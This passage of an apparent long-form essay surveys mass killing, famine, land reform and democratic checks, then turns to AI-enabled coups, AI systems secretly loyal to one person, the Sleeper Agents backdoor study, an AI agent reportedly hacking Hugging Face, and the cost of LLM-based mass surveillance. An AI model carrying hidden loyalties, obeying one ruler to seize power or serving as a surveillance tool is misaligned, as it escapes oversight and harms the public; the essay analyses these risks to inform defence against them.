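The Khmer Rouge, Cambodia's communist movement, seized more than Stalin or Mao did. Within days of capturing Phnom Penh in April 1975, they marched its roughly two million people into the countryside. They abolished money, markets and private property, and assigned nearly everyone to work on farms or irrigation projects. By 1977 most families had to eat in communal halls, and many local officials punished people who gathered their own food.

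A few party leaders under Pol Pot made the decisions, and most Cambodians did not know who they were. The party did not publicly admit its existence until September 1977. Its 1976 plan called for three tons of rice per hectare, about three times the usual pre-war harvest. Local officials who fell short risked execution, so many falsely claimed to have met the target and sent away rice their own workers needed.

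Leaders who saw the results blamed enemies, much as Stalin had. Ieng Thirith, the minister of social affairs, toured the north-west in 1976 and found sick and homeless people working in the fields. She concluded that hostile agents had infiltrated the party. The party then purged local officials, whose replacements had even more reason to hide failure.

Cambodians needed permission to travel, and guards and mines made the borders deadly to cross. People could also be killed for complaining. At S-21, a prison in Phnom Penh, interrogators tortured people into naming supposed accomplices, and guards killed at least 12,000 prisoners, many of whom had been loyal members of the Khmer Rouge. No group inside the country could stop the government, and the killing ended only when Vietnam invaded and captured Phnom Penh in January 1979.

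Michael Vickery estimated that Cambodia had about 740,000 excess deaths under the Khmer Rouge, while Ben Kiernan estimated about 1.7 million, or a fifth of the population. Demographers for the UN-backed tribunal in Phnom Penh put the figure between 1.75 and 2.2 million and estimated that about 800,000 of these deaths were violent. Executions therefore account for a much larger share of the deaths than in the Soviet and Chinese famines. Civil war and heavy American bombing had already ruined much of the country's farming by 1975, so the Khmer Rouge did not cause all the early hunger. But they refused most foreign aid and exported rice while people starved.

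### The totals in *The Black Book of Communism*

People who argue that redistribution leads to mass death often say that communism killed 100 million people. The figure comes from Stéphane Courtois's introduction to *The Black Book of Communism* (1997), a collection by French historians. He lists 65 million deaths in China, 20 million in the Soviet Union and 2 million in Cambodia, and his figures for all countries add up to about 94 million.

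Two of the main contributors, Nicolas Werth, who wrote the Soviet chapters, and Jean-Louis Margolin, who wrote about China and Cambodia, publicly accused Courtois of being obsessed with reaching 100 million. Werth put the Soviet total at about 15 million. The American historian J. Arch Getty pointed out that famine caused more than half of the deaths, and argued that famine is not the same as deliberate killing.

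Courtois's defenders reply that these famines were not natural disasters, because governments seized food and kept the hungry from leaving. They also argue that correcting the death toll by several million would not change the moral judgment. The estimates given here for the Soviet famine, the Chinese famine and Cambodia add up to between 22 and 58 million deaths.

Werth and Margolin were right that the total was inflated. Getty's distinction matters more for judging the guilt of individual leaders than for deciding how much power a government can safely have, because a ruler who starves millions by mistake and cannot be corrected is about as dangerous as one who does it on purpose. But the total of 94 million is a poor measure of how dangerous redistribution is, because it also includes victims of civil wars, political purges and labour camps.

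### Land reform in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Three of China's neighbours also took land from landlords soon after the Second World War. None of these reforms led to famine or mass killing.

In Japan, American occupation authorities pushed the government into buying about a third of all farmland between 1946 and 1950 and selling it cheaply to tenants. Inflation made the landlords' compensation almost worthless, so the purchases were close to confiscation. Farmers elected local committees to carry out the reform, each with five tenants, three landlords and two farmers who owned their land. The share of land farmed by tenants fell from about 46 per cent to about 10 per cent. Some landlords sued over the price but lost in the Supreme Court in 1953.

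South Korea limited landholdings to three hectares in 1950 and promised landlords one and a half times the annual harvest for their land. Taiwan set a similar limit in 1953 and paid two and a half times the annual harvest, in bonds and shares of state companies. People in both countries had little protection against a violent government. Taiwan's rulers had killed thousands of people after an uprising in 1947, and South Korea's government killed many thousands of suspected leftists in 1950. But neither government killed landlords as a class or starved farmers.

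The main difference from the communist cases is that after the seizure, farmers in all three countries owned their new land and kept most of what they grew. The governments still controlled part of the food supply. Taiwan, for example, made farmers trade rice for fertiliser on bad terms, which worked as a hidden tax. But these governments took much less than Stalin's did, and families could store food, change crops or look for work in town.

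These reforms also took place under favorable conditions that other governments may lack. The United States paid for much of the region's recovery and pressed its allies to help small farmers, because it feared communist revolution. Taiwan's rulers had just arrived from the mainland and owned little land on the island, so they lost little by taking it from others.

### Why dictators carry out most land reforms

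Democracies have rarely taken land on a large scale, which makes it hard to conclude that governments should simply redistribute property democratically. In *Autocracy and Redistribution*, the political scientist Michael Albertus collected data on land reforms and found that dictatorships redistribute land more often than democracies do. *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (Davies, Mehlum and colleagues, 2022) cites his estimate that Latin American governments took and redistributed 128 million hectares between 1930 and 2008, more than three times the area of Japan.

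Albertus (2015), in *A Theory of Land Reform*, argues that large land reforms are harder when institutions limit a ruler's power. Landowners can use a parliament to delay a law or a court to raise the price of their land. A dictator faces fewer such obstacles, and he may want to ruin landowners who could otherwise pay for his overthrow. Davies and his co-authors also examine how an autocrat can use land reform to strengthen his position.

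Most of these dictatorships did not cause a famine. Peru's military government took close to half of the country's farmland in the decade after 1969 without mass death. Mexico's ruling party redistributed huge areas in the 1930s but did not let peasants sell or mortgage the land, so they still depended on officials for credit and had good reason to vote for the party that provided it.

Albertus's finding is a problem for anyone who wants to confiscate the wealth of AI companies. The courts and legislatures that could prevent abuse would also make confiscation difficult, and the governments best able to carry it out would be those with the fewest checks. The finding is less of a problem for taxes and pensions, which democracies have expanded gradually over generations.

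### Seizure, monopoly and the lack of checks

The table compares the main cases. It counts a government as controlling food and work if most people could get neither without its permission.

| Case | Seized private property | Controlled food and work | Effective checks on rulers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1929–33 | Yes | Yes | No | Famine and deadly deportations |
| China, 1947–52 | Yes | No | No | About a million or more killings, no great famine |
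| China, 1958–61 | Yes | Yes | No | The deadliest famine on record |
| China, 1962–76 | Already seized | Yes | No | Political killings, no great famine |
| Cambodia, 1975–79 | Yes | Yes | No | Famine and mass executions |
| Japan, 1946–50 | Yes, with low compensation | Partly | Yes | No famine or mass killing |
| Taiwan, 1949–53 | Yes, with compensation | Partly | Few | No famine, no mass killing of landlords |
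| Peru, 1969–79 | Yes, with low compensation | No | Few | No famine or mass killing |

Seizing property did not by itself cause famine. China is an especially useful case because the same party ruled throughout. It took the landlords' land without causing a famine, and famine came only after it had also taken control of the peasants' food and movement. The seizures still killed at least a million people in China, where the party encouraged villagers to attack landlords as enemies, and hundreds of thousands of exiled peasants in the Soviet Union.

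State control over food and work made the famines possible because officials could empty a village's barn and keep its people from looking for food elsewhere. The villagers had even less freedom than Hayek's worker with only one possible employer, who could still buy bread from someone else. Party officials decided who ate, which fits Djilas's argument that they were the real owners of public property. Yet this control did not always lead to famine. After 1961 China kept its communes and its grain monopoly, but the state's share of the harvest fell to about 10 per cent by 1965, and no famine on that scale happened again. Hungary and East Germany also collectivised their farms without mass starvation.

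The lack of checks on Stalin and Mao best explains why the disasters lasted so long. Both heard about the hunger while there was still time to save millions of people, and neither had to fear an election, a hostile newspaper or a court. The economist Amartya Sen makes a similar argument about famine in general. But Taiwan and Peru had few checks and no famine, so unchecked rule was not enough on its own to cause one either.

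The evidence therefore points most strongly to state control of all food and work, combined with rulers whom nobody could correct. Their separate contributions are hard to measure because the two nearly always occurred together. Most peasants did not want to join collective farms, and a government that needed their votes could hardly have forced them to. Democracies have had state-run farms and voluntary communes, such as Israel's kibbutzim, but people could leave them and buy food elsewhere.

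Britain in the Second World War is perhaps the closest a democracy has come to this kind of control. The government bought and rationed most basic foods and could order people into jobs. There was no famine, and infant mortality was lower at the end of the war than at the beginning. Parliament, the courts and a partly censored press continued to work. This suggests that such checks can make even extensive control safe for a few years, though farms also stayed private and nearly everyone expected the controls to end.

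Ideology is also hard to separate from the other causes. Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot all wanted to transform their countries within a few years and blamed failure on enemies. Rulers with more modest aims might have used the same powers less brutally. But people with such ambitions could do little harm on this scale until they controlled the food supply.

A government that confiscates shares in a technology company is less alarming than one that also decides who may eat, work or travel. A basic income would leave farms and shops with many owners, but if AI had replaced most workers, many families might have no other income. An official who could cancel their payments could then make them go hungry, even if the state owned no farms.

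## Mass killing and famine under dictatorships, democracies and empires

Most officials who could make people go hungry never do it. Communist history alone cannot explain why some do, because communist governments combined radical ideology with dictatorship and often came to power through war. Looking at other governments that killed large numbers of people makes it easier to separate these causes, and suggests another, the exclusion of the victims from politics. A government with advanced AI and ordinary aims might be fairly safe if ideology matters most, but if exclusion matters most, even a democracy could be dangerous to people it does not treat as full members.

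### Rummel's count of democide

The political scientist R. J. Rummel made the best-known attempt to count the people governments murdered in the twentieth century. His term for this, democide, means the intentional killing of unarmed people by government agents acting under official policy. It includes deaths in labour camps and deliberate famines, but not soldiers killed in battle. *Death by Government* (Rummel 1994) gives a total of 169,198,000 for the first 88 years of the century. Rummel later raised his figure for the whole century to 262 million, about six times the number of people who died in combat.

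Rummel collected more than 8,000 published estimates of death tolls. For each episode he reported a range, usually chose the average or the median, and added up the results. This method cannot correct for estimates that are mostly too high. A single high figure can also distort an average. If three writers put a death toll at 1, 2 and 12 million, the average is 5 million even if the last figure is baseless.

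Barbara Harff, a political scientist who studies genocide, wrote that Rummel's numbers almost always lean towards the highest guesses. His Soviet total of 61.9 million is about four times Nicolas Werth's. Much of the gap comes from the labour camps, where Rummel thought almost 40 million people had probably died. Soviet records that historians could read after 1991 list about 1.6 million deaths in camps and labour colonies between 1930 and 1953. The records leave out many prisoners who were released close to death, but adding them would still leave the figure far below 40 million.

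The world total also depends heavily on judgments about intent. Rummel's website, *20th Century Democide*, explains how he raised his total from 174 million to 262 million. Two revised judgments account for the increase, which makes up a third of the final figure. He added 38 million for Mao's famine, which he had previously counted as zero, and 50 million for European and other colonies, where he had counted only 870,000.

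The colonial revision weakens Rummel's main conclusion, that "power kills, and absolute power kills absolutely" and that democracy is the cure. Britain and France had elected parliaments and two of the largest empires. Harff also objects that Rummel presented a probability as a certainty. Saudi Arabia, for example, is one of the most authoritarian countries in the world but executes people in the hundreds, not the millions. In her view, a government's power makes mass killing possible but does not cause it.

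Even much lower estimates put the number of victims in the tens of millions, and many died under non-communist governments. *The 20th century's Bloodiest "Megamurderers" according to Prof. R.J. Rummel* (2018) reproduces Rummel's list of nine rulers, five of whom were communists. He attributes about 36 million deaths in total to the other four: Hitler, Chiang Kai-shek of China, Tojo Hideki of Japan and Yahya Khan of Pakistan.

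### Nazi Germany, Indonesia and Rwanda

A government can kill on this scale without abolishing private property. Nazi Germany took the homes and businesses of Jews but left most industry in private hands, and in the 1930s it sold state holdings in banks and steel to investors. It murdered between five and six million Jews, and about three million Soviet prisoners of war died in its custody. Hitler's party had won a third of the vote in November 1932, in the last free election, and he became chancellor legally. His government took away German Jews' citizenship in 1935, but most of the Jews it murdered had never been German citizens and lived in Poland, the Soviet Union and other countries that Germany invaded. The systematic killing began during the invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941.

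Indonesia's army blamed the Communist Party, then a legal organisation with about three million members, for the murder of six generals on 1 October 1965, and set out to destroy communism. Over the following months soldiers and civilian militias killed between 500,000 and a million people, according to *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (Harff, 2003). In parts of Java and Bali, communists had campaigned for land reform and occupied fields, and some landowners helped kill them.

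In 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda's government and army organised the killing of 500,000 to a million people, mostly Tutsi, in about 100 days. The extremists were fighting a civil war against a mainly Tutsi rebel force and opposed a peace agreement that would have made them share power. Soldiers and militias led the killing, and many thousands of ordinary people joined in, often with machetes.

These three governments had very different beliefs, but all were at war or claimed that enemies inside the country were about to take it over, and all described their victims as a danger to the nation.

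### War, ideology and dictatorship

Harff listed 37 genocides between 1955 and 2001, counting any campaign to destroy an ethnic, religious or political group, whatever the number of victims. All but one took place during or soon after an internal war, a revolution or the collapse of a regime. More than 90 other such crises did not lead to mass murder, so she looked for what distinguished those that did.

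She compared 35 crises that led to such a campaign with 91 that did not, using conditions in each country a year earlier. She used logistic regression, which estimates how much each condition changes the odds of an event when the others stay the same. Six conditions raised the odds. Past upheaval and foreign trade are matters of degree, so for these the table compares the 75th percentile (a level higher than in three-quarters of the cases) with the 25th (higher than in only a quarter).

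| Condition in a country already in crisis | Odds of mass murder, compared with countries without it |
|---|---|
| The government was an autocracy | 3.50 times higher |
| There had been another genocide since 1955 | 3.39 |
| The country traded little with others | 2.58 |
| The rulers came mainly from an ethnic minority | 2.56 |
| The rulers held an exclusionary ideology | 2.55 |
| The past 15 years had been more violent | 1.70 |

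A country in crisis with none of these six risk factors had about a 3 per cent chance of mass murder. The chance was 9 per cent if autocracy was its only risk factor, and 90 per cent if it had all six.

An exclusionary ideology is a set of beliefs that justifies persecuting or eliminating some category of people. Harff included strict Marxism-Leninism, rigid anti-communism, ethnic supremacy and rule by religious law, so her result does not show that communism is worse than the others. The result is also less certain than her result for autocracy. If ideology made no difference, chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about 7 times in 100, compared with 3 times in 100 for autocracy.

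Democracy may protect people more than these odds imply, because established democracies rarely have such crises. Partial democracies, especially poor ones, have them more often than autocracies do.

The model sorted about three-quarters of the cases correctly, but Harff had built it from those same cases. Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, re-examined it with more than ten years of new data and found it gave no usable forecast without changes. His adjusted version also cast doubt on two of the warning signs, an earlier genocide and rulers from an ethnic minority.

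Governments also kill civilians for military reasons. Guerrillas rely on villagers for food and shelter, so an army that cannot catch the guerrillas may attack the villagers. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) tested this on 147 wars between 1945 and 2000, defining mass killing as at least 50,000 intentional civilian deaths within five years. Mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. The risk was greatest when the guerrillas had strong local support or seriously threatened the regime.

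*Varieties of civil war and mass killing* (Krcmaric 2018) used newer, more detailed data and found the reverse. Mass killings were more likely to begin in conventional civil wars, where armies fight each other openly, than in guerrilla wars. Krcmaric argues that soldiers fighting guerrillas often have to win civilians over by protecting them. Researchers agree that war makes mass killing more likely, but they still disagree about which kinds of war are the most dangerous.

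Elected governments have also attacked civilians in guerrilla wars. Downes's *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* examines Britain's use of indiscriminate violence in its war against the Boers of South Africa from 1899 to 1902. British troops burned farms and moved families into camps, where about 28,000 Boers, mostly children, and at least 14,000 Black Africans died. In 1901 the campaigner Emily Hobhouse told the British public about the camps, opposition politicians took up the cause, and conditions for the Boers improved. The camps for Black Africans received much less attention.

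### How much democracy it takes

Holding elections does not by itself stop a government from abusing people. Davenport and Armstrong (2004), in *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights*, studied repression around the world between 1976 and 1996 and found that democracy made no difference below a certain level. Above that level, repression fell fairly steadily as democracy increased. Most earlier researchers had assumed that each step towards democracy reduced repression by the same amount. Davenport and Armstrong used two methods that do not assume this, and both gave the same result. One fits a curve that can bend anywhere, and the other treats each level of democracy as a separate category.

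*Violence Breeds Violence* (Rivera Celestino, 2012) puts that level at 8 on the Polity scale, a widely used rating of political institutions with a maximum of 10. Small reforms in an autocracy may therefore achieve little. In Morocco, for example, a constitutional referendum and parliamentary elections in 2011 did not reduce repression, according to *Does Democracy Constrain Rulers or Pacify Dissidents?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2015).

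*Peace by Piece*, a related study of 144 countries by Armstrong and Davenport, compared how different parts of democracy affect repression. Open competition between political groups mattered most, even more than formal limits on the executive, but no single institution reduced repression much without the others.

Even strong democracies protect people less well when their governments face violent opponents. Rivera Celestino cites research finding that elections and a free press helped end torture only where no insurgents were fighting the government. His own study of 49 democracies found more abuse where there were more murders. He suggests that frightened voters support harsh policing and that elected leaders do not fully control their police.

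In 1989 Sri Lanka's elected government was close to losing to a Marxist rebel movement, the JVP, and it let the army act without restraint. Death squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people within months, by Harff's figures. Most of the victims were young men from poor villages who belonged to the country's Sinhalese majority, so exclusion from politics cannot explain every mass killing. Voters did not remove the governing party until 1994.

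The Polity scale rates how leaders compete for power and what limits them, but not how many people can vote. It gives the United States the top score in 1900, when women in most states and nearly all Black southerners could not vote. A study that relies on this scale may therefore miss the people a democracy is most likely to harm.

### Sen's argument about famine

Democracies have a better record on famine than on war. Amartya Sen argues that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with regular elections and a fairly free press. His earlier research showed that people can starve while food is on sale nearby because they have lost the income to buy it. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he reasons that a famine rarely affects more than a tenth of a country's people, so a government can usually prevent one cheaply by giving them paid work or cash. Dictators do not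 go hungry and cannot lose an election, so they may not act. Elected leaders have a reason to act because voters can remove them, and newspapers report where people are starving.

India is his main example. It had repeated famines under British rule but has had none on that scale since independence in 1947, despite serious droughts. When harvests failed in the state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the government employed as many as five million people at a time on public works, and their wages let them buy food from elsewhere.

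Critics of Sen's claim point to smaller famines under elected governments. In Malawi in 2002, hundreds or perhaps thousands of people died after officials sold the national grain reserve. In Niger in 2005, an elected president denied there was a famine while aid workers treated tens of thousands of malnourished children. Sen's defenders can reply that these were not functioning democracies, but the claim becomes true by definition if any famine disqualifies a country. A safer claim is that no famine that killed millions has struck the voters of an established democracy. Democracies also tend to be richer and more peaceful than autocracies, which may explain part of the pattern, though India was still very poor when its great famines stopped.

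Elections do less to prevent deaths from chronic hunger than to prevent famine. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that it produced more extra deaths every eight years than China's great famine had. Newspapers report a drought that empties villages, but they usually don't report the death of a malnourished child from diarrhoea.

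### Bengal in 1943

By most later estimates, two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. Japan had captured Burma the year before, which cut off rice imports. British officials then removed rice and boats from coastal districts to keep them from an invading army, and a cyclone damaged the winter harvest. Prices rose far beyond what farm labourers and fishermen could pay. Amartya Sen estimated that Bengal had more food in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine. His critics argue that the harvest figures were unreliable and that plant disease destroyed much more of the crop than he assumed.

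The war cabinet in London rejected or only partly met several requests to send grain. Its defenders say ships were desperately scarce, but it kept large food stocks in Britain, where rationing left the population healthier. Bengal had an elected provincial government, but few Bengalis could vote for it, the British governor could overrule it, and Bengalis had no vote on the cabinet in London.

A free press helped even without votes, though not quickly. In August 1943 *The Statesman*, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, published photographs of people dying in the streets. A new viceroy, Lord Wavell, used the army to distribute food from late October, but many of the victims had already died by then.

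The Bengal famine is a counterexample to Sen's claim only if the claim covers everyone a democracy rules. Sen reasonably does not count colonies as democracies, but this means an elected government's interest in preventing famine may extend only to its own voters.

### Indigenous peoples and Japanese Americans

Some of the people democracies have treated worst lived inside their borders. When California became a state in 1850, white men could vote but Native Americans could not. State law also kept Native Americans from testifying against white people in court. The historian Benjamin Madley estimates in *An American Genocide* (2016) that California's Native population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1873. Disease, hunger and forced labour caused many of the deaths, but soldiers, militias and settlers killed at least 9,000 people and perhaps 16,000. Elected legislators paid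 for many of the militia expeditions, and Congress repaid much of the cost.

In Queensland, which had its own elected parliament from 1860, a government force called the Native Police attacked Aboriginal communities for decades, and settlers also killed many Aboriginal people. Few of the killers kept records. Estimates of Aboriginal deaths in frontier violence range from about 20,000 across Australia to more than 60,000 in Queensland alone.

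Exclusion does not always lead to mass killing. In 1942, after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the US government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes on the west coast and held them in guarded camps. About two-thirds were American citizens. Most of their parents were immigrants from Japan, whom the law barred from citizenship however long they had lived in the country. Guards shot and killed several people, and many families lost homes and businesses, but there was no mass killing.

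The usual checks worked slowly and only in part. Most newspapers and politicians supported the removal, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Korematsu v. United States* in December 1944. The court ruled in another case the same day that the government could not keep holding citizens it accepted were loyal. Congress apologised in 1988 and paid each survivor $20,000. The danger has not disappeared. Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Democracy Does Not Always Improve Human Rights* cites early survey research in which Americans were more willing to accept the torture of a prisoner with an Arabic name.

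Many Japanese Americans could vote, but they made up only about 0.1 per cent of the population, so politicians could ignore them. Voting protects a small and unpopular group only if courts or other voters also defend the group.

### Mann on democracy and ethnic cleansing

In *The Dark Side of Democracy* (2005), the sociologist Michael Mann argues that democracy itself can encourage ethnic violence. He says the danger begins when a majority treats "the people" who are supposed to rule as one ethnic group, so that everyone else seems to have no right to share the country. He thinks mass killing becomes likely when two groups claim the same territory, each has a realistic hope of ruling it, and war or political crisis brings extremists to power.

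Mann argues that settlers who governed themselves were often deadlier to indigenous peoples than distant imperial officials were. An Australian case supports him. In 1838, when a British governor still ruled New South Wales, the authorities hanged seven men for murdering about 28 Aboriginal people at Myall Creek. Courts almost never punished settlers this way again, including after the colony gained an elected government in the 1850s. But London was not a reliable protector, because imperial officials had also ignored or ordered many massacres.

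Mann's accusation is narrower than his book's title suggests. He accepts that stable democracies are less likely than autocracies to commit murderous cleansing, and he thinks countries that are becoming democratic are the most dangerous. Harff likewise says that failed attempts at democracy contributed to mass murder in Rwanda and Burundi. But the governments that carried out the largest ethnic killings, such as those of Nazi Germany and the Ottoman Empire, were dictatorships at the time and had either destroyed democracy or never allowed it to develop.

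Valentino disagrees with Mann about how much public support mass killing needs. Kalyvas (2016) summarises Valentino's view that a small group can do most of the killing while the rest of the population knows little or watches. If Valentino is right, tolerant voters offer only weak protection once such a group controls the army. Rwanda fits Mann's account better because so many civilians took part, although the government and its militias organised them.

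No single explanation seems adequate for all these cases. War or political crisis comes before most mass killings, and autocracy makes it easier for rulers to respond with murder. Ideology and exclusion mostly affect who is killed. Communist rulers targeted class enemies, Indonesia's army targeted communists, and elected settler governments allowed the killing of people who had no vote.

### Why death tolls cannot show that private rulers would be safer

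Rummel's total of 262 million victims does not show that companies are safer than governments, because it counts only democide, which means killing by governments. It includes a private killing only if officials were behind it. Harff also left out two campaigns, against the Aché people of Paraguay between 1962 and 1972 and against Igbo people in northern Nigeria in 1966, because private groups had done the killing without the government's involvement. She excluded Angola in 1961–62 because it was a colony.

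Other data have similar gaps. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's early-warning system for mass killings does not cover killings that an army commits in another country, a rule that would exclude most of the Holocaust. The museum says this choice is not a moral judgment, and it may make forecasting easier, but researchers cannot use such data to compare governments with empires or companies.

A more basic problem is that states have had nearly all the means of killing on a large scale. Suppose that 200 governments have armies able to kill 100,000 civilians, and ten of them, or 5 per cent, do so. Suppose also that none of 50,000 large companies has such an army, and none kills 100,000 people. We could not tell from this what a company with an army would do. A fair comparison would need many private rulers with the power of a state, and there have been only a few.

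The few private rulers in this record also caused mass deaths. Besides the East India Company and Leopold in the Congo, they include the Dutch East India Company, which conquered the Banda Islands in 1621 to control the nutmeg trade. Its forces killed, enslaved or drove out nearly all of the islands' perhaps 15,000 inhabitants, leaving about 1,000. Private merchants also ran most of the Atlantic slave trade. Of the roughly 12.5 million Africans forced onto slave ships, about 1.8 million died during the crossing. States share the blame, because governments chartered many of these businesses and enforced laws that treated people as property. But profit was enough to motivate the merchants, without a radical ideology or a dictator's orders.

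The same selection problem prevents anyone from concluding that companies are worse. Colonial trading companies operated far from home, among people their shareholders never met, whereas a modern company has customers and employees who can object. A company that no longer needed customers or employees might lose that restraint. An AI company with enough force to rule a territory would probably count as a de facto government under Rummel's definition, and its murders would then be democide.

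## Whether AI frees rulers from depending on soldiers, police and officials

The mass killings of the twentieth century needed many people to carry them out. Stalin needed officials to search villages for grain, and Rwanda's extremists needed militias and thousands of civilians with machetes. Every order passed through people who could refuse it, delay it, warn the victims, tell a journalist or change sides. Too few did, so the need for their cooperation is a weak limit on rulers, but it has sometimes been the only limit left, and AI could remove it.

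### When soldiers refuse

On 18 August 1991 senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security police, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. They sent tanks into Moscow the following day. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building with a large crowd around it. The plotters planned to storm the building on the night of 20 August. Officers of Alpha, the KGB unit that would have led the attack, refused to take part, and several army commanders also held back. Accounts differ about who refused first, but the plotters, who formally commanded one of the largest armies in the world, could not get a few hundred men to attack the building. The next morning the defence minister withdrew his troops and the coup collapsed.

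Refusing orders does not stop a ruler who can find replacements. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Army, refused to lead it against protesters in Beijing. The Communist Party replaced Xu and sent him to prison, and in June his former troops took part in the massacre of protesters.

The fewer people a coup depends on, the more likely it is that all of them will obey. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each 90 per cent likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If machines that always obey replace 15 of them, the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

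Real officers, however, watch one another, and the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers mostly join the side they expect to win because they want to avoid fighting other soldiers. So a ruler might not need to automate his whole army, because a few units that were certain to obey could persuade everyone else that resistance was hopeless.

### Three ways to do without helpers

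Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine what could happen if people seeking power no longer needed human supporters. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and can control robots able to replace soldiers.

AI that replaced soldiers and civil servants might openly obey one office-holder, such as a president, and nobody would be left to refuse his orders. This could happen without a plot, because a commander-in-chief has a legitimate reason to want military systems that obey him. Training AI to follow only lawful orders is hard, because in a constitutional crisis a president and a court may disagree about what the law requires, and the AI would have to take a side. It could try to predict how a committee of judges would rule, but Davidson and colleagues warn that an AI that deferred completely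 to a committee would let the committee stage a coup. An army at war might deploy such AI before anyone solves this problem.

AI might also have a hidden loyalty to one person while appearing to serve others. An executive whose AI systems did his company's research could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could do the same to its successors, one of which might eventually design weapons that an army buys. There is some evidence that hidden behaviour can survive safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, though it was much simpler than loyalty to a person. Davidson and colleagues accept that in 2025 it would have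 been hard to plant such a loyalty in a leading model without co-workers noticing. It would be easier if AI replaced those co-workers.

Even if armies and ministries never adopted AI widely, a few people might have far better AI than everyone else. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of an AI as capable as a human expert. They divide the company's expected computing power, 10²³ operations a second, by estimates of a human brain's, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The result is very uncertain, and it assumes that AI will use computing power as efficiently as a brain does. But even a million copies working for one person could look for flaws in an army's computers, or design weapons and run the factories that made them, with no human employees to raise the alarm. Rivals with similar AI could find and repair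 the same flaws, so this danger depends on having a long lead over them.

These factors can reinforce one another. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, the US government puts all advanced AI development under a single director. He replaces his researchers with AI that obeys only him, then has it build a hidden loyalty into every later system, including the army's robots. When the president moves towards war, the robots surround the White House.

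The scenario shows how the steps could fit together, but it is not evidence that they will. Davidson and colleagues say that all three risk factors require AI far more advanced than existed when they wrote, in April 2025. They call the risk alarmingly high but don't give a probability or say how many leaders would want to seize power. AI has become better at hacking since then, as the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 demonstrated. Taking over an army would still be much harder, because most of its weapons need human crews.

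### Why heads of state are likely culprits

Davidson and colleagues think the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup are the leaders of AI companies, military officials and heads of state. A company executive is in the best position to plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system, while a head of state can make a lot of progress toward a coup without breaking the law.

A president usually commands the armed forces already, and he can demand access to the most capable AI on grounds of national security. In an emergency, he may be able to use it with little legislative oversight. Governments also have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could have every opponent's tax returns, building permits and campaign accounts examined for violations, while ignoring those of his allies. Replacing the staff of an electoral commission with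 AI that obeyed him would remove officials whose job is to check his power.

Military and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any in mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An elected leader who dismantles checks on their power one at a time does not have to overcome that loyalty until late in the process, when AI might have replaced many of the soldiers.

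In Bueno de Mesquita's theory, a ruler has to please a "winning coalition", which automation would shrink. This is a serious objection to restraining AI companies by placing their work under the president. Davidson and colleagues want governments to supervise the companies more closely but advise against a single national project unless other dangers make it necessary.

It also matters whether AI obeys a particular person or whoever lawfully holds the office. In the second case, a president who loses an election loses control of the AI, as he now loses control of the army. But if he disputes the result, somebody has to decide which candidate the AI will obey. Today thousands of officers and officials decide for themselves whom to obey, and a president has to persuade many of them.

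### The Stasi and the price of reading

Surveillance may be the first part of repression that a ruler can automate. The Stasi, communist East Germany's secret police, needed many people for it. In 1988 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 informants, according to the Stasi Records Office. Deutsche Welle's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that the usual estimate of informants had been 174,000 until a historian raised it. Jedlitschka (2012) calculates in *The Lives of Others* that the Stasi had one employee for every 180 of East Germany's 16.4 million people, while the KGB had one for every 595 citizens. Counting informants too, the Stasi had one person for every 59.

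Even so, the Stasi could follow only a little of what people said. Suppose each East German said or wrote 20,000 words a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, enough to cover six people. Reading everything would have taken 2.7 million readers, about 30 times its full-time staff.

A language model could do this reading cheaply. Companies charge for models by the token, a short piece of text that is often less than a word. Until the end of 2026, Google charges $0.375 per million tokens of input for one of its Gemini models if the customer can wait for the results. At that price the calculation is:

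| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Population | 16.4 million |
| Words per person per day (assumed) | 20,000 |
| Tokens per word (assumed) | 1.5 |
| Tokens per day for the whole country | 492 billion |
| Cost per day | $184,500 |
| Cost per year | $67 million |

This comes to about $4 a year for each citizen. Assuming a Stasi officer would cost $30,000 a year at today's wages, the same money would pay for about 2,200 officers, or 2.5 per cent of the full-time staff. Google's price doubles on 1 January 2027, which would raise the annual cost to $135 million. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, listed its V4 Flash model at $0.14 per million input tokens in August 2026, and at that price the annual cost would be $25 million.

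The sum covers only input, and anything the model writes, including its reasoning, costs extra. At DeepSeek's output price of $0.28 per million tokens, a 300-word note on every citizen every day would add less than $1 million a year, but long reasoning could add much more. The sum also excludes the cost of recording people's conversations, turning them into text and storing them. Much of this is easier than in 1988, because people now write many of their messages on phones, though some are encrypted. Finally, the sum assumes that a cheap model can recognise a joke or a code word.

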